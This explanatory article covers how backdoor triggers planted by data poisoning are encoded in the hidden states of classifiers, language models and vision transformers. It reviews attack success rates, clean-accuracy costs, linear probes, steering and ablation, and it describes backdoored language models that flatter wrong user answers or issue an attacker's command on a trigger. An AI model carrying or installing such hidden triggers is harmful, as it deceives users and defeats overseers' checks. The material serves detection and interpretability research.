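# How backdoor triggers are encoded in neural networks, and what this costs in clean accuracy

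## Backdoors, hidden states and linear probes

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network then gives an output the attacker chose in advance, but otherwise performs about as well as other networks trained for the same task. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with a small part of the training data, though anyone who can change the trained network's weights can also plant one. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, where a single white pixel in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit could serve as a trigger. Work on text classifiers and language models followed. Tests on ordinary inputs tend to miss backdoors because the testers would have to guess the trigger. Much of the research therefore examines the network's internal activations to learn how the trigger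 is represented, whether a simple classifier can detect it, and how much the backdoor reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### A film-review classifier with a backdoor

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained an LSTM to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates an internal state as it goes. They used 10,000 training reviews, half of them positive. Before training the network as usual, they inserted an innocuous sentence at a random place in some of the negative reviews and changed the labels of those reviews to positive. The sentence was "I watched this 3D movie" or a longer version that mentioned friends and a cinema.

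The sentence is the *trigger*. The *target class* is the label the attacker wants (here, positive), and the *source class* is the true label of the inputs that carry the trigger (here, negative). The *poison rate* is the share of training examples that carry both the trigger and the attacker's label; a rate of 1% here means 100 reviews. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's output, and *clean accuracy* is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger.

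With a fifteen-word trigger and a 1% poison rate, the attack success rate (ASR) was 95.47%. Clean accuracy was 84.37%, compared with 84.50% for the same network trained on clean data. Shorter triggers and fewer poisoned reviews were less effective. The five-word trigger gave an ASR of 57.52% with 50 poisoned reviews and 96.76% with 200. Dai and Chen tried eighteen combinations of trigger length and poison rate. Clean accuracy was lower than that of the network trained on clean data in all eighteen, but never by much more than one percentage point.

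Researchers normally compute ASR only on test inputs whose true label is not the target, which is how *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) defines it. If the target label is positive, a positive review that is still classified as positive with the trigger added is no evidence of a backdoor. A classifier with no backdoor can still have an ASR above zero because it makes ordinary errors. For example, a classifier that is right 84.5% of the time, with errors spread evenly over both classes, labels about 15% of negative reviews positive.

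*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences on image classifiers, adds a third measure, *robust accuracy*, which is the share of triggered inputs that still get their true label. Robust accuracy and ASR sum to one when there are two classes, but can sum to less when there are more, because a triggered input can then be assigned to a class that is neither its true label nor the attacker's target. A defence may therefore break the backdoor without restoring the correct label.

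The same terms apply to models that generate text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when the prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The target here is a behaviour rather than a class, and ASR is the share of triggered prompts on which the model adopts the wrong suggestion.

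### The loss that installs it

Suppose the training set has $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, and the attacker modifies those with indices in a set $K$. Each modified input $x_i^*$ contains the trigger, and its label becomes the target $y^*$. In the standard setup, which Chen, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Textual Backdoor Attacks Can Be More Harmful via Two Simple Tricks*, write out formally, the poisoned examples replace their originals, and the network $F_\theta$ minimises ordinary cross-entropy $\ell$ over the mixture. With the poison rate $\rho = |K|/N$, that loss splits into two averages:

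$$L(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{N-|K|}\sum_{i \notin K} \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)}_{\text{clean term}} \;+\; \rho\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i^*), y^*\big)}_{\text{poisoned term}}$$

At a 1% poison rate, the clean term of the loss has 99 times the weight of the poisoned one. The attack still works because the two terms hardly conflict. Almost no clean review contains the trigger sentence, so a network that outputs "positive" whenever the sentence appears barely raises the clean term and greatly lowers the poisoned one.

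How easily the network learns this solution depends on the trigger. Chen and colleagues used a *syntactic* trigger, a sentence structure rare in the training data, on BERT, a transformer language model they trained to classify sentiment. The attack success rate (ASR) was 97.91% at a 20% poison rate and 51.59% at 1%. In the *label-consistent* variant, the attacker modifies only examples that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels. The formula stays the same, but the poisoned inputs also contain real evidence for their label, so the network relies less on the trigger.

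Nothing in this loss constrains the network's insides. It scores outputs only, and many different internal arrangements would score equally well. (Some attackers add a further term, the probing loss, that does act on the internal representation.)

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A *hidden state* is the vector of activations that a layer computes for an input or for one of its tokens (words or pieces of words). In Dai and Chen's classifier, a small network takes the LSTM's last hidden state and outputs the label. Most later work is on transformers, the architecture of BERT and current chat models, which keep one hidden state per token and update it at each layer.

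Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, give the standard account. Each token starts as a vector $h_0$. Every layer has an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of them computes an update and adds it to the running total. Leaving out normalisation steps, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

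$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \big(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\big).$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*. Every component reads from it and adds to it.

An attention module consists of several *attention heads*, and heads are the only components here that move information between tokens. For the token at position $t$, a head computes a weight $A_{t,t'}$ for each position $t'$ it can draw on, then adds the weighted mix

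$$W_O \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, W_V\, h_{t'}$$

to the stream at $t$, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices that determine what the head copies and in what form. An MLP works on one position at a time. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of the middle vector is a *neuron*, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly it is active.

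A trigger sentence in the middle of a review enters the residual stream only at its own positions. If the classifier predicts the label from the hidden state at the last token, some attention head has to carry information about the trigger there, directly or in several hops, for the label to change. Something also has to turn that information into the label "positive". Early heads might move the information and a late MLP might convert it, or dozens of components might each do a small part. Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever a component adds at layer 2 is still there at layer 10 unless a later component cancels it.

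### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers train on the hidden states of a frozen model, meaning that the model's own weights no longer change. For the yes-or-no question whether an input contains the trigger, it has the form

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h_\ell + b)}}$$

with a learned vector $w$, a learned number $b$, and an output that estimates the probability that the trigger is present. Geometrically, the probe projects the hidden state onto the direction $w$ and checks which side of a threshold it falls on.

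To train a linear probe, researchers run triggered and clean inputs through the model, store the hidden states at some layer and token position, and fit the probe's weights $w$ and bias $b$ by minimising cross-entropy. If the probe is accurate on inputs it has not seen, the trigger is *linearly decodable* at that layer. Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random triggered input above a random clean one, and guessing gives 0.5. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes large-scale probing by TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoored models. The researchers stored the last token's hidden state after every transformer block and trained a probe for each trigger in every model.

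The *trigger direction* is the average difference between the hidden states of triggered inputs and those of the same inputs without the trigger. It is similar to the probe's $w$ and often serves the same purpose, but it needs no training. The two vectors can differ because $w$ is trained to separate the two groups as well as possible, which the average difference does not always do.

Probes are kept linear because a large enough nonlinear classifier can work out nearly anything about the input from the hidden states, including things the model never computed. But this restriction means that a failed probe shows only that the information is not available in linear form at that layer and position. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that such a failure is weak evidence that the information is absent.

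### Readable, used, produced

Finding the trigger with a probe at layer 8 doesn't show that the backdoor is located there. People easily confuse the two, but going from one to the other involves at least three separate claims.

A probe tests only whether the trigger's presence can be read from a layer's hidden states. Later components may not use that information.

To test whether a model uses the trigger information in its hidden states, researchers have to change those states and observe the output. One way is *steering*, which adds the trigger direction to the hidden states of clean inputs to see whether the model behaves as if the trigger were there. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) steers a ten-class classifier by adding $\alpha d_\ell$ to the features of clean inputs, where $d_\ell$ is an estimated backdoor direction. At $\alpha = 0$, the mean probability of the target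 class was about 7%, near chance. It rose smoothly as $\alpha$ grew and levelled off after $\alpha = 1$, where the features reach their triggered position. Such a test is informative only if one shared direction works on inputs that were not used to estimate it. Adding each input's own displacement from its clean to its triggered state would just recreate the triggered state, so the model would respond as it does to the trigger.

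The opposite intervention is *ablation*, which removes something and checks whether the backdoor still fires. For a single direction $w$, the researcher subtracts the hidden state's component along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If ablating the probe's direction makes the attack success rate (ASR) collapse while clean accuracy holds, the model was relying on that direction. If neither changes, the result is hard to interpret, because the hidden state may also encode the trigger along another direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its subtitle that single-direction ablation is not a test of necessity. Training a new probe on the ablated states is a useful check. If the new probe still detects the trigger, the first ablation did not remove the information. Barez and colleagues describe a procedure that repeatedly fits a probe and projects out what it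 finds.

**A given component produces it.** The residual stream complicates this one, because a signal that is readable at layer 10 may have entered at layer 1. But the sum also offers a way in. Any linear readout of the stream splits into one contribution per component:

$$w^\top h_\ell = w^\top h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(w^\top \mathrm{Attn}_k + w^\top \mathrm{MLP}_k\big)$$

A large term marks a component that writes along the probe's direction, but that component may not affect the output. To test whether it does, researchers use *component-wise patching*. They run the model on a triggered review and on the same review without the trigger, then copy one head's or one MLP's output from the clean run into the triggered run. If the label flips back to negative, the attack depended on what that component did with the trigger. Copying from the triggered run into the clean one tests whether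 the component's output is enough to set off the backdoor. Redundancy also complicates patching, because two heads that do the same job can each look unnecessary when researchers patch them one at a time.

Khilar's experiment shows that fine-tuning can leave a readable trace of a backdoor in weight changes that the backdoor works almost as well without. He didn't probe hidden states. He ranked the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning's changes to the early layers' weights act on each one. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token came from the trigger phrase. When he restored all the weights he had read to their original values, the ASR was still 0.97.

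### What to compare a probe with

Because a trigger phrase is part of the input, it will change a model's hidden states as long as they still contain information about the input words. A probe may well detect this difference even if the model was never poisoned. On its own, 99% probe accuracy could therefore mean either that the backdoor has created a strong internal signal or only that the text contains an odd phrase.

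In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) rewrote seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last MLP of an agent model and changed nothing else. The edited model issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases. For a given context, the hidden states up to the input of that MLP are identical in the backdoored and original models, so a trigger probe on any of them gets the same score on both. That score may be high, because each edited neuron's gate is itself a linear function of the hidden state, fitted to be positive at its assigned step in triggered contexts and strongly negative otherwise. The reliability of these gates suggests that the unedited layers already made the trigger easy to read.

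The most informative control for a probe on a backdoored model is the same probe, trained on the same inputs, on a model of the same architecture that was never poisoned. The difference between the two probes' accuracies is what poisoning added. Ideally, the control model has also had the same fine-tuning on clean data, because fine-tuning changes a model even without poisoning. Khilar found a correlation of +0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model in how conspicuous each token looked in their weights. He recovered triggers only after standardising each token's score against a handful of clean fine-tunes.

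An older control tests whether the probe is just memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels and reporting the difference in accuracy, which they call *selectivity*. In *Refit the Probe*, for example, probes for the parity of a sequence reached at least 99.97%, while probes on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline. That rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the information comes from poisoning, because shuffling the labels destroys their link to the phrase in clean and poisoned models alike. Random-label scores also depend partly on the model being probed. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), they fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one.

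*Excess Separability*, a paper on test questions that leak into training data, recommends also comparing a probe with the best classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of inputs. No probe can beat this baseline when the trigger is a fixed phrase, because a plain text search already scores 100%. The comparison is more informative when the trigger is a syntactic structure or a style. For phrases, the TrojAI researchers had a neater solution. They inserted a false trigger, consisting of only the last word of the real one, into one version of their clean data so that a probe could not succeed merely by recognising that word.

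Published probe results do not always include a comparison with an unpoisoned model. Chen and colleagues froze their poisoned BERT and trained a linear classifier to separate poisoned sentences from clean ones. It reached 89.02% for the syntactic trigger and 85.07% for a writing-style trigger. They give no figure for an unpoisoned BERT, which may well represent syntax and style too. The style attack also selects a trigger style that a probing model can easily distinguish from ordinary text, so poisoning probably does not account for all of the 85.07%.

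## Why poisoned training makes a trigger linearly readable

An unpoisoned network may already represent an odd phrase clearly enough for a linear probe to find it. Poisoning strengthens this signal, and at the last layer part of the increase is guaranteed, because a working backdoor has to move triggered inputs across the hyperplane that separates their original class from the target class. Whether a probe can also tell triggered inputs from genuine members of the target class depends on how training arranges the hidden states, which the training loss does not determine.

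### What the readout requires

Most classifiers and language models end in a linear *readout*. The network computes a final hidden state $h$ and gives each possible output $k$ the score $W_k^\top h + b_k$, where $W_k$ is a learned vector and $b_k$ a learned number. The highest score wins. Take two inputs whose true label is the source class $s$. One is clean, and the network labels it correctly. The other contains the trigger, and the network assigns it to the target class $t$. Then $s$ outscores $t$ on the first input, and $t$ outscores $s$ on the second:

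$$(W_t - W_s)^\top h_{\text{clean}} + (b_t - b_s) \;<\; 0 \;<\; (W_t - W_s)^\top h_{\text{trig}} + (b_t - b_s)$$

This is a linear probe with $w = W_t - W_s$ and $b = b_t - b_s$. The two hidden states lie on opposite sides of its hyperplane. The probe needs no training because $w$ and $b$ come from the network's own weights.

Because the inequality holds for every such pair, it gives a lower bound on probe accuracy. If the attack success rate (ASR) is $a$ and accuracy on clean source-class inputs is $c$, this probe correctly classifies at least $(a+c)/2$ of an even mix of triggered and clean source-class inputs. In Dai and Chen's film-review classifier, $a$ was 95.47%. If the overall clean accuracy of 84.37% also held for negative reviews, the lower bound would be about 90%. An attacker can't remove this separation without lowering the ASR or the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs.

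The argument covers only the hidden state that feeds the readout. Earlier layers feed into that state through nonlinear steps, so they could hold the trigger information in a form that no linear probe picks up. The argument also covers only one source class at a time. Suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$, and the scores for classes A, C and the target class B are $-h$, $h$ and 1. The network then outputs A when $h$ is below −1, C when it is above 1, and B in between. If triggered inputs from A and C all land at 0, the attack is perfect, and a threshold can separate them from the clean inputs of either source class, but no single threshold separates them from both.

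Parekh (2026) states a version of the last-layer argument as a formal proposition in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, a paper on backdoors in language models that reason in a sequence of hidden states instead of written steps. The proposition is that if ASR and clean accuracy are both above zero, the difference of the two readout vectors separates at least one triggered hidden state from at least one clean one.

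Taken literally, the proposition is very weak. It guarantees separation for only one pair of points, as Parekh acknowledges. Some hyperplane separates any two distinct points, so the proposition adds only which direction separates them. Even an unpoisoned classifier meets the proposition's conditions, because its ordinary errors put its ASR above zero. Parekh relies on trained probes to support any stronger claim. Those probes reached an AUROC of 1.0, even on a model with a 1% poison rate and an ASR of only 64%.

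The readout direction can't explain that result, though. ProntoQA's answers are True or False, and the attack flips the correct one, so triggered and clean inputs each fall on both sides of the readout hyperplane. A probe that separates them perfectly must use some other direction, and the proposition doesn't guarantee that one exists. Much of the separation may come from the trigger word itself. Parekh tabulates these probe scores only for poisoned models, so the tables don't show whether a probe on a clean model would do as well.

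### Triggered inputs and genuine target-class inputs

The last-layer argument is about how triggered inputs differ from clean inputs of the *source* class, not from clean inputs of the target class, which also fall on the target side of the hyperplane.

A two-coordinate example illustrates the gap. Let every clean source-class input have the hidden state $(-2, 0)$ and every clean target-class input $(2, 0)$. The readout uses only the first coordinate and outputs the target class when it is positive. If every triggered source-class input also has the hidden state $(2, 0)$, the attack success rate and clean accuracy are both 100%.

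Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect poisoned inputs, using data that is half poisoned, a quarter clean source class and a quarter clean target class. The probe can identify the clean source-class inputs, but the poisoned inputs and the clean target-class inputs are all at $(2, 0)$, so it must give them the same label. The most accurate label is "poisoned", which is right for the poisoned half of the data and wrong for the target-class quarter. The probe's accuracy is therefore 75%, and more training data or better fitting can't raise it.

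If we move the triggered inputs to $(2, 3)$, a probe that checks whether the second coordinate exceeds 1.5 is right every time. The readout ignores that coordinate, so the predictions, attack success rate, clean accuracy and training loss stay the same. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore give probe accuracies of 75% and 100%.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which classes the clean inputs come from, so a reported accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the mix. With the triggered inputs still at $(2, 0)$, a probe would score 100% if all the clean inputs came from the source class and 50% if they all came from the target class.

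*Neural collapse* gives some reason to expect the first arrangement. Late in training, a classifier's hidden states for each class tend to shrink towards a single point. Poisoned examples carry the target label, so complete collapse would put them exactly where the genuine target-class inputs are. Parekh reports that poisoning sharply reduced the spread of triggered states within each class. In the ProntoQA model, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance fell from 647,367 to 56. But a ratio of 56 is still far from complete collapse, and the supervised probe detected the trigger easily, even though unsupervised clustering of the same model's states performed close to chance.

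### A neuron that turns towards the trigger

The loss doesn't force triggered inputs into a place of their own, but the way networks learn might still put them there. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse a model small enough to solve exactly. Its inputs belong to two equally common classes. Source-class inputs scatter around a mean $\mu$ and target-class inputs around $-\mu$, with the same Gaussian noise. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the source-class examples, adds a trigger $\alpha v$ to each and changes its label. Here $v$ is a direction of length one and $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength. (As a share of the whole training set, the poison rate is $\pi/2$.)

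The network has only one unit, a *quadratic neuron*, whose output is

$$f(x) = c + w^\top x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\,(u^\top x)^2.$$

A positive $f(x)$ indicates the source class and a negative $f(x)$ the target class. The first two terms form an ordinary linear classifier. The third term projects the input onto a *feature direction* $u$, squares the result and multiplies it by a learned weight $\beta$. Seddik and Seddik fit the neuron by least squares on unlimited data in two cases. In the first, $\beta$ is zero and only the linear classifier remains, which represents networks whose features stay fixed while the output weights adapt. In the second, the neuron uses the squared feature and $u$ adapts to the data, which represents *feature learning*.

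Their main results assume a hidden trigger, meaning that $v$ is uncorrelated with the difference between the classes after the noise is rescaled to unit variance. Let $A$ be the trigger's shift in standard deviations of noise. If $u$ points at the trigger, $u^\top x$ is centred on 0 for both clean classes and on $A$ for triggered inputs. Its square averages 1 for clean inputs and $A^2 + 1$ for triggered ones. A small negative $\beta$ therefore pulls triggered inputs strongly towards the target class and hardly moves clean ones.

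If $u$ is at right angles to the trigger, the squared feature has the same distribution in all three groups, and least squares sets $\beta$ to zero. In between, for a feature uncorrelated with the class difference and a small $\pi$, the fitted weight is

$$\beta \approx -\,\pi\,\alpha^2\,(u^\top v)^2\;\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)},$$

where $S$ is the distance from each class mean to the midpoint between them, again in standard deviations of noise. With no poison, $\beta$ is zero whatever $u$ is, because the clean task has no use for a squared feature. With poison, a standard least-squares calculation shows that the squared feature lowers the training loss by about $\beta^2/4$. That saving grows with the fourth power of the overlap $u^\top v$, so a network that is free to change $u$ can reduce its loss by turning it towards the trigger.

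Seddik and Seddik set $u$ to the best-aligned direction in their main theorems. To check how far training turns $u$ toward the trigger, they trained all the parameters together in one setting with $\pi = 0.1$. The overlap reached 95% of its maximum for a trigger of $A = 4$ but only 64% for $A = 16$. In their theory, partial alignment is enough once it exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of the maximum, which is 56% at $\pi = 0.1$, so the stronger trigger passed this threshold by a small margin. The theory describes where training ends up but gives little information about how long it takes. A random starting direction in a high-dimensional space barely overlaps with the trigger, so the initial pull toward the trigger is weak.

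Seddik and Seddik don't train probes, but a probe's accuracy can be calculated from their set-up. A threshold at $A/2$ along the well-aligned feature separates triggered inputs from clean inputs of *either* class with accuracy $\Phi(A/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $A = 4$ that is 97.7%. In the two-coordinate picture, a triggered input keeps its source-class value of −2 in the first coordinate and moves far along the second, say to $(-2, 6)$. The readout adds the two coordinates and gets a positive number, so it outputs the target class. Clean inputs at $(\pm 2, 0)$ keep their labels, and a probe on the second coordinate separates them from triggered inputs without error.

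In this model, the trigger is linearly readable in the raw input because it is a fixed shift. Training only makes the network keep and use that direction, which a fixed random feature would mostly lose. Real triggers, such as a sentence at a random position or a rare syntax, are not fixed shifts of the input, so earlier layers would first have to turn them into something similar, a step the theory doesn't cover.

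### How strong the trigger has to be

In the same model, a trigger has to be stronger when the attacker poisons fewer examples. Without feature learning, poisoning tilts the linear classifier against the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. The trigger moves a test input a distance $\alpha$ along that direction, so the input's score shifts in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. To keep this shift constant as $\pi$ falls, $\alpha$ has to grow as $\pi^{-1/2}$.

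With feature learning, $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and the squared feature multiplies it by another $\alpha^2$, so the shift is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the shift constant as $\pi$ falls, $\alpha$ only has to grow as $\pi^{-1/4}$. Cutting the poison by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger about 3.2 times stronger with feature learning, compared with 10 times stronger without it.

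The paper's limiting formulas also give absolute values. For $S = 1.5$, where clean accuracy is about 93%, an ASR of 90% requires these trigger shifts, in standard deviations of noise:

| Share of source class poisoned | Without feature learning | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

With very little poison, the highest ASR an attacker can reach levels off at $\Phi\big((1+S^2)/S\big)$, or 98.5% for $S = 1.5$, with or without feature learning. This is because noise along the direction that distinguishes the classes makes the attack fail on a few triggered inputs, however strong the trigger is.

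A trigger along a direction in which the data already vary a lot needs a larger $\alpha$, because a given shift is then fewer standard deviations. (The paper's commentary says the reverse at one point, but its own definition of trigger strength, $T = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$ with noise covariance $\Sigma$, settles it.)

Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for a finding by Souly and colleagues, who reported that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. The connection looks loose, because under both scaling laws a trigger of fixed strength needs a constant *fraction* of poisoned examples, so the number would have to grow with the training set. Feature learning reduces how much stronger the trigger must be to make up for a smaller fraction, but the fraction still matters.

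### Clean accuracy in the model

In this theory, clean accuracy is $\Phi(S)$ plus a correction of order $\pi^2$, with or without feature learning. If $\pi$ is 1%, $\pi^2$ is 0.01%, so the backdoor barely reduces clean accuracy.

Relabelling some source-class examples makes the neuron slightly more likely to output the target class, so it misclassifies a few more clean source-class inputs and a few fewer clean target-class inputs. Because the classes are mirror images of each other and equally common, these changes cancel to first order in overall clean accuracy. The paper's expansion gives the size of each change as $\pi\,\varphi(S)(1+S^2)/S$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For $S = 1.5$ and $\pi = 1\%$, accuracy falls by about 0.28 percentage points on the source class and rises by the same amount on the target class.

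Seddik and Seddik's conclusion that the attack leaves no first-order trace in accuracy holds for the average over balanced classes. Accuracy on each class does change to first order, as does the average on a test set where one class is more common. The change is small, so a defender would need a large test set and a clean model for comparison to detect it.

### What the image experiments check

The theory assumes Gaussian noise with the same covariance in both classes, a single neuron and unlimited training data. Seddik and Seddik tested it on synthetic data and on three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each value of $\pi$ between 1% and 36%, they searched for the weakest trigger that reached a given ASR. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 with feature learning and −1/2 without it on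 all four datasets.

For the image datasets, the experiment estimated each class's mean and the shared covariance, then trained on 10,000 artificial points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with those values instead of on the images themselves. It confirms the algebra for realistic means and covariances and for a finite sample, but it doesn't test whether the law holds for the non-Gaussian structure of real images. It also tests no fraction below $\pi = 1\%$, so the predictions for much smaller fractions are extrapolations.

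Their table of accuracies is harder to reconcile with the theory. On MNIST with $\pi = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 1$, ASR is 97% with feature learning and 15% without it, a large difference in the direction the theory predicts. Clean accuracy should be the same in both cases under the theory, but it is 97% with feature learning and 85% without it. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance the best possible classifier is linear, so adding a squared feature should not raise clean accuracy by twelve points. The two models probably differ in some other way, which may explain part of the gap in ASR. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding ASRs are 53% and 33%, and 33% is about the ordinary error rate of a linear model with 66% clean accuracy.

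In each column of the table, clean accuracy changes by no more than about one percentage point as $\pi$ rises from 1% to 5%. This fits the prediction, although the table has no unpoisoned row for comparison. In a separate experiment, Seddik and Seddik trained a neural network with and without feature learning. With feature learning, a weaker trigger was enough at every poison fraction they tried.

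### Orthogonality and linearity

*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 attacks on full-sized image classifiers and found that the networks learn the backdoor much faster than the main task. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a small patch as the trigger, the attack success rate was 100% after 10 epochs, when clean accuracy was 71%. Clean accuracy took until epoch 100 to reach 94%.

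They therefore treat the backdoor and the clean task as two tasks that the network learns one after the other, and ask why the second doesn't erase the first. Let $\theta_b$ be the network's weights once it has learned the backdoor and $\theta_c$ its weights once it has also learned the clean task. For a triggered input $x_b$, a first-order approximation gives

$$f(x_b;\theta_c) \approx f(x_b;\theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b;\theta_b)^\top(\theta_c - \theta_b).$$

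If the change in weights is perpendicular to the gradient, the last term is zero and the backdoor is unchanged. This approximation assumes that the network's features stay fixed during the second phase, which Seddik and Seddik say leads to underestimating backdoors. The assumption may still be reasonable here if the features that detect the trigger have formed by then.

Zhang and colleagues measure *orthogonality* as the angle between the average loss gradients on a batch of triggered inputs and a batch of clean ones. They count about 70° as orthogonal in practice. The angle was 79° for the patch attack after full training. It was 43° for the composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary image content, about the same as the 42° they list for a clean model.

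The angle is indirectly related to readability. For a single input, the gradient of the readout weights is the output error multiplied by the hidden state. If a triggered input and a genuine target-class input produce similar errors, the angle between their readout gradients equals the angle between their hidden states. In the two-coordinate example, that angle is 0° with triggered inputs at $(2, 0)$ and 56° with triggered inputs at $(2, 3)$. A large angle therefore suggests that triggered inputs have their own representation, but only weakly, because the published measure averages over all classes and all of the network's weights.

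Zhang and colleagues measure how linearly neurons respond to small changes in their input. In each layer, they select the 3% of neurons that contribute most on triggered inputs, add random noise to what those neurons receive, and fit a linear regression from the changes in input to the changes in output. The regression's $R^2$, the share of variation that it explains, was 0.99 for the patch attack, 0.68 for the composite attack and 0.47 for a clean model. They attribute the high values to triggers driving neurons to very large activations, a range in which the common ReLU activation function is exactly linear. Even an $R^2$ near 1 doesn't mean that a hyperplane divides triggered inputs from clean ones, which is what a linear probe tests.

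Zhang and colleagues predict that defences which prune neurons or make the network unlearn the backdoor work best when orthogonality is high. Their CIFAR-10 results, which include orthogonality scores for thirteen of the attacks, only partly support this. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that appear to serve the backdoor, cut ASR to below 6% for nine of the thirteen. ASR stayed above 60% for the other four, which were the composite attack, an attack that overlays a reflection on the image (61°), SIG (72°) and Lira (73°). Yet fine-pruning nearly eliminated an attack that uses an Instagram filter, which scored only 62°. The results for SEAM, an unlearning method, fit the prediction better. SEAM left an ASR of 52% for the composite attack and 27% for the reflection attack, but less than 4% for the other eleven.

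Linearity predicts well whether Neural Cleanse will detect an attack. This defence tries to reconstruct the trigger by optimisation and flags a model when the result is unusual. On CIFAR-10, it missed all six attacks with linearity below 0.9 and caught six of the seven above that. Zhang and colleagues expected linearity to matter more for statistical detectors that look for separate groups of hidden states, but one such detector, based on clustering, caught four of the six low-linearity attacks.

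The poison rate made little difference to the angle or the linearity. For patch triggers at poison rates of 1%, 10% and 50%, the angle stayed between 78° and 80° and linearity between 0.96 and 0.99. Clean accuracy was 93.87%, 93.65% and 93.22%, compared with 93.76% for a clean model.

Restricting the attack to one source class had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues trained networks in which a patch changed the label of only one class, so the network had to combine the trigger with evidence about the input's true class. The angle fell to 47–50°, although ASR on the chosen class was still 92–96%. After fine-pruning, ASR was 7–50%, depending on the pair of classes, compared with about 1% for the unrestricted patch. Linearity stayed at 0.95 or higher.

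## The trigger as a direction, layer by layer

A working backdoor has to move triggered inputs towards the target class at the last hidden layer. Measurements on image and language models suggest that earlier layers often shift every triggered input in the same way too, although a backdoor can work without this. At some depth, the shifts are similar enough for researchers to switch the backdoor on or off with a single vector. In image models, that depth depends mainly on the kind of trigger.

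### From paired images to one vector

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It also adds a token called [CLS], which collects information from the patches and whose final hidden state feeds the readout. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) looked for trigger directions in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with twelve layers. They used backdoored models published by the BackdoorBench project for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, image datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes. The poison rates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

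The models covered seven attacks. BadNet and TrojanNN add the same patch to every image, and Blended mixes a faint picture of Hello Kitty into the whole image. The other four triggers vary with the image. WaNet warps it slightly, BPP reduces its colour levels, and SSBA and InputAware generate a new pattern for each image.

For $N$ clean images $x_i$ and their triggered versions $x_i^*$, the trigger direction at layer $\ell$ is

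$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_\ell(x_i^*) - h_\ell(x_i)\big).$$

Both images in a pair show the same picture, so its content largely cancels out and the average effect of the trigger remains. Karayalçin and colleagues computed one version of the direction from the [CLS] token alone. They computed another by joining the hidden states of all tokens into one long vector, which has separate entries for each position in the image.

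To test a direction, they added it to the hidden states of clean images at one layer and counted how many images moved to the target class. They also subtracted it from triggered images and counted how many returned to their true label. Their averages cover the 33 models with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90%. Adding the all-token direction moved 93.7% of clean images to the target class, close to the real trigger's 97.7%. Subtracting it restored the true label of 53.8% of triggered images, compared with 2.1% without steering. Adding the [CLS] direction moved only 67.6% of clean images, and subtracting it restored only 21.3% of triggered ones.

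These figures probably understate what steering can do. Karayalçin and colleagues didn't tune the steering strength, and they intervened at only one layer. They chose the layer where the two success rates combined rose most from the previous layer, which may not be the layer where they were highest. Steering only [CLS] also leaves traces of the trigger in the patch tokens, and later attention heads can copy them back into [CLS].

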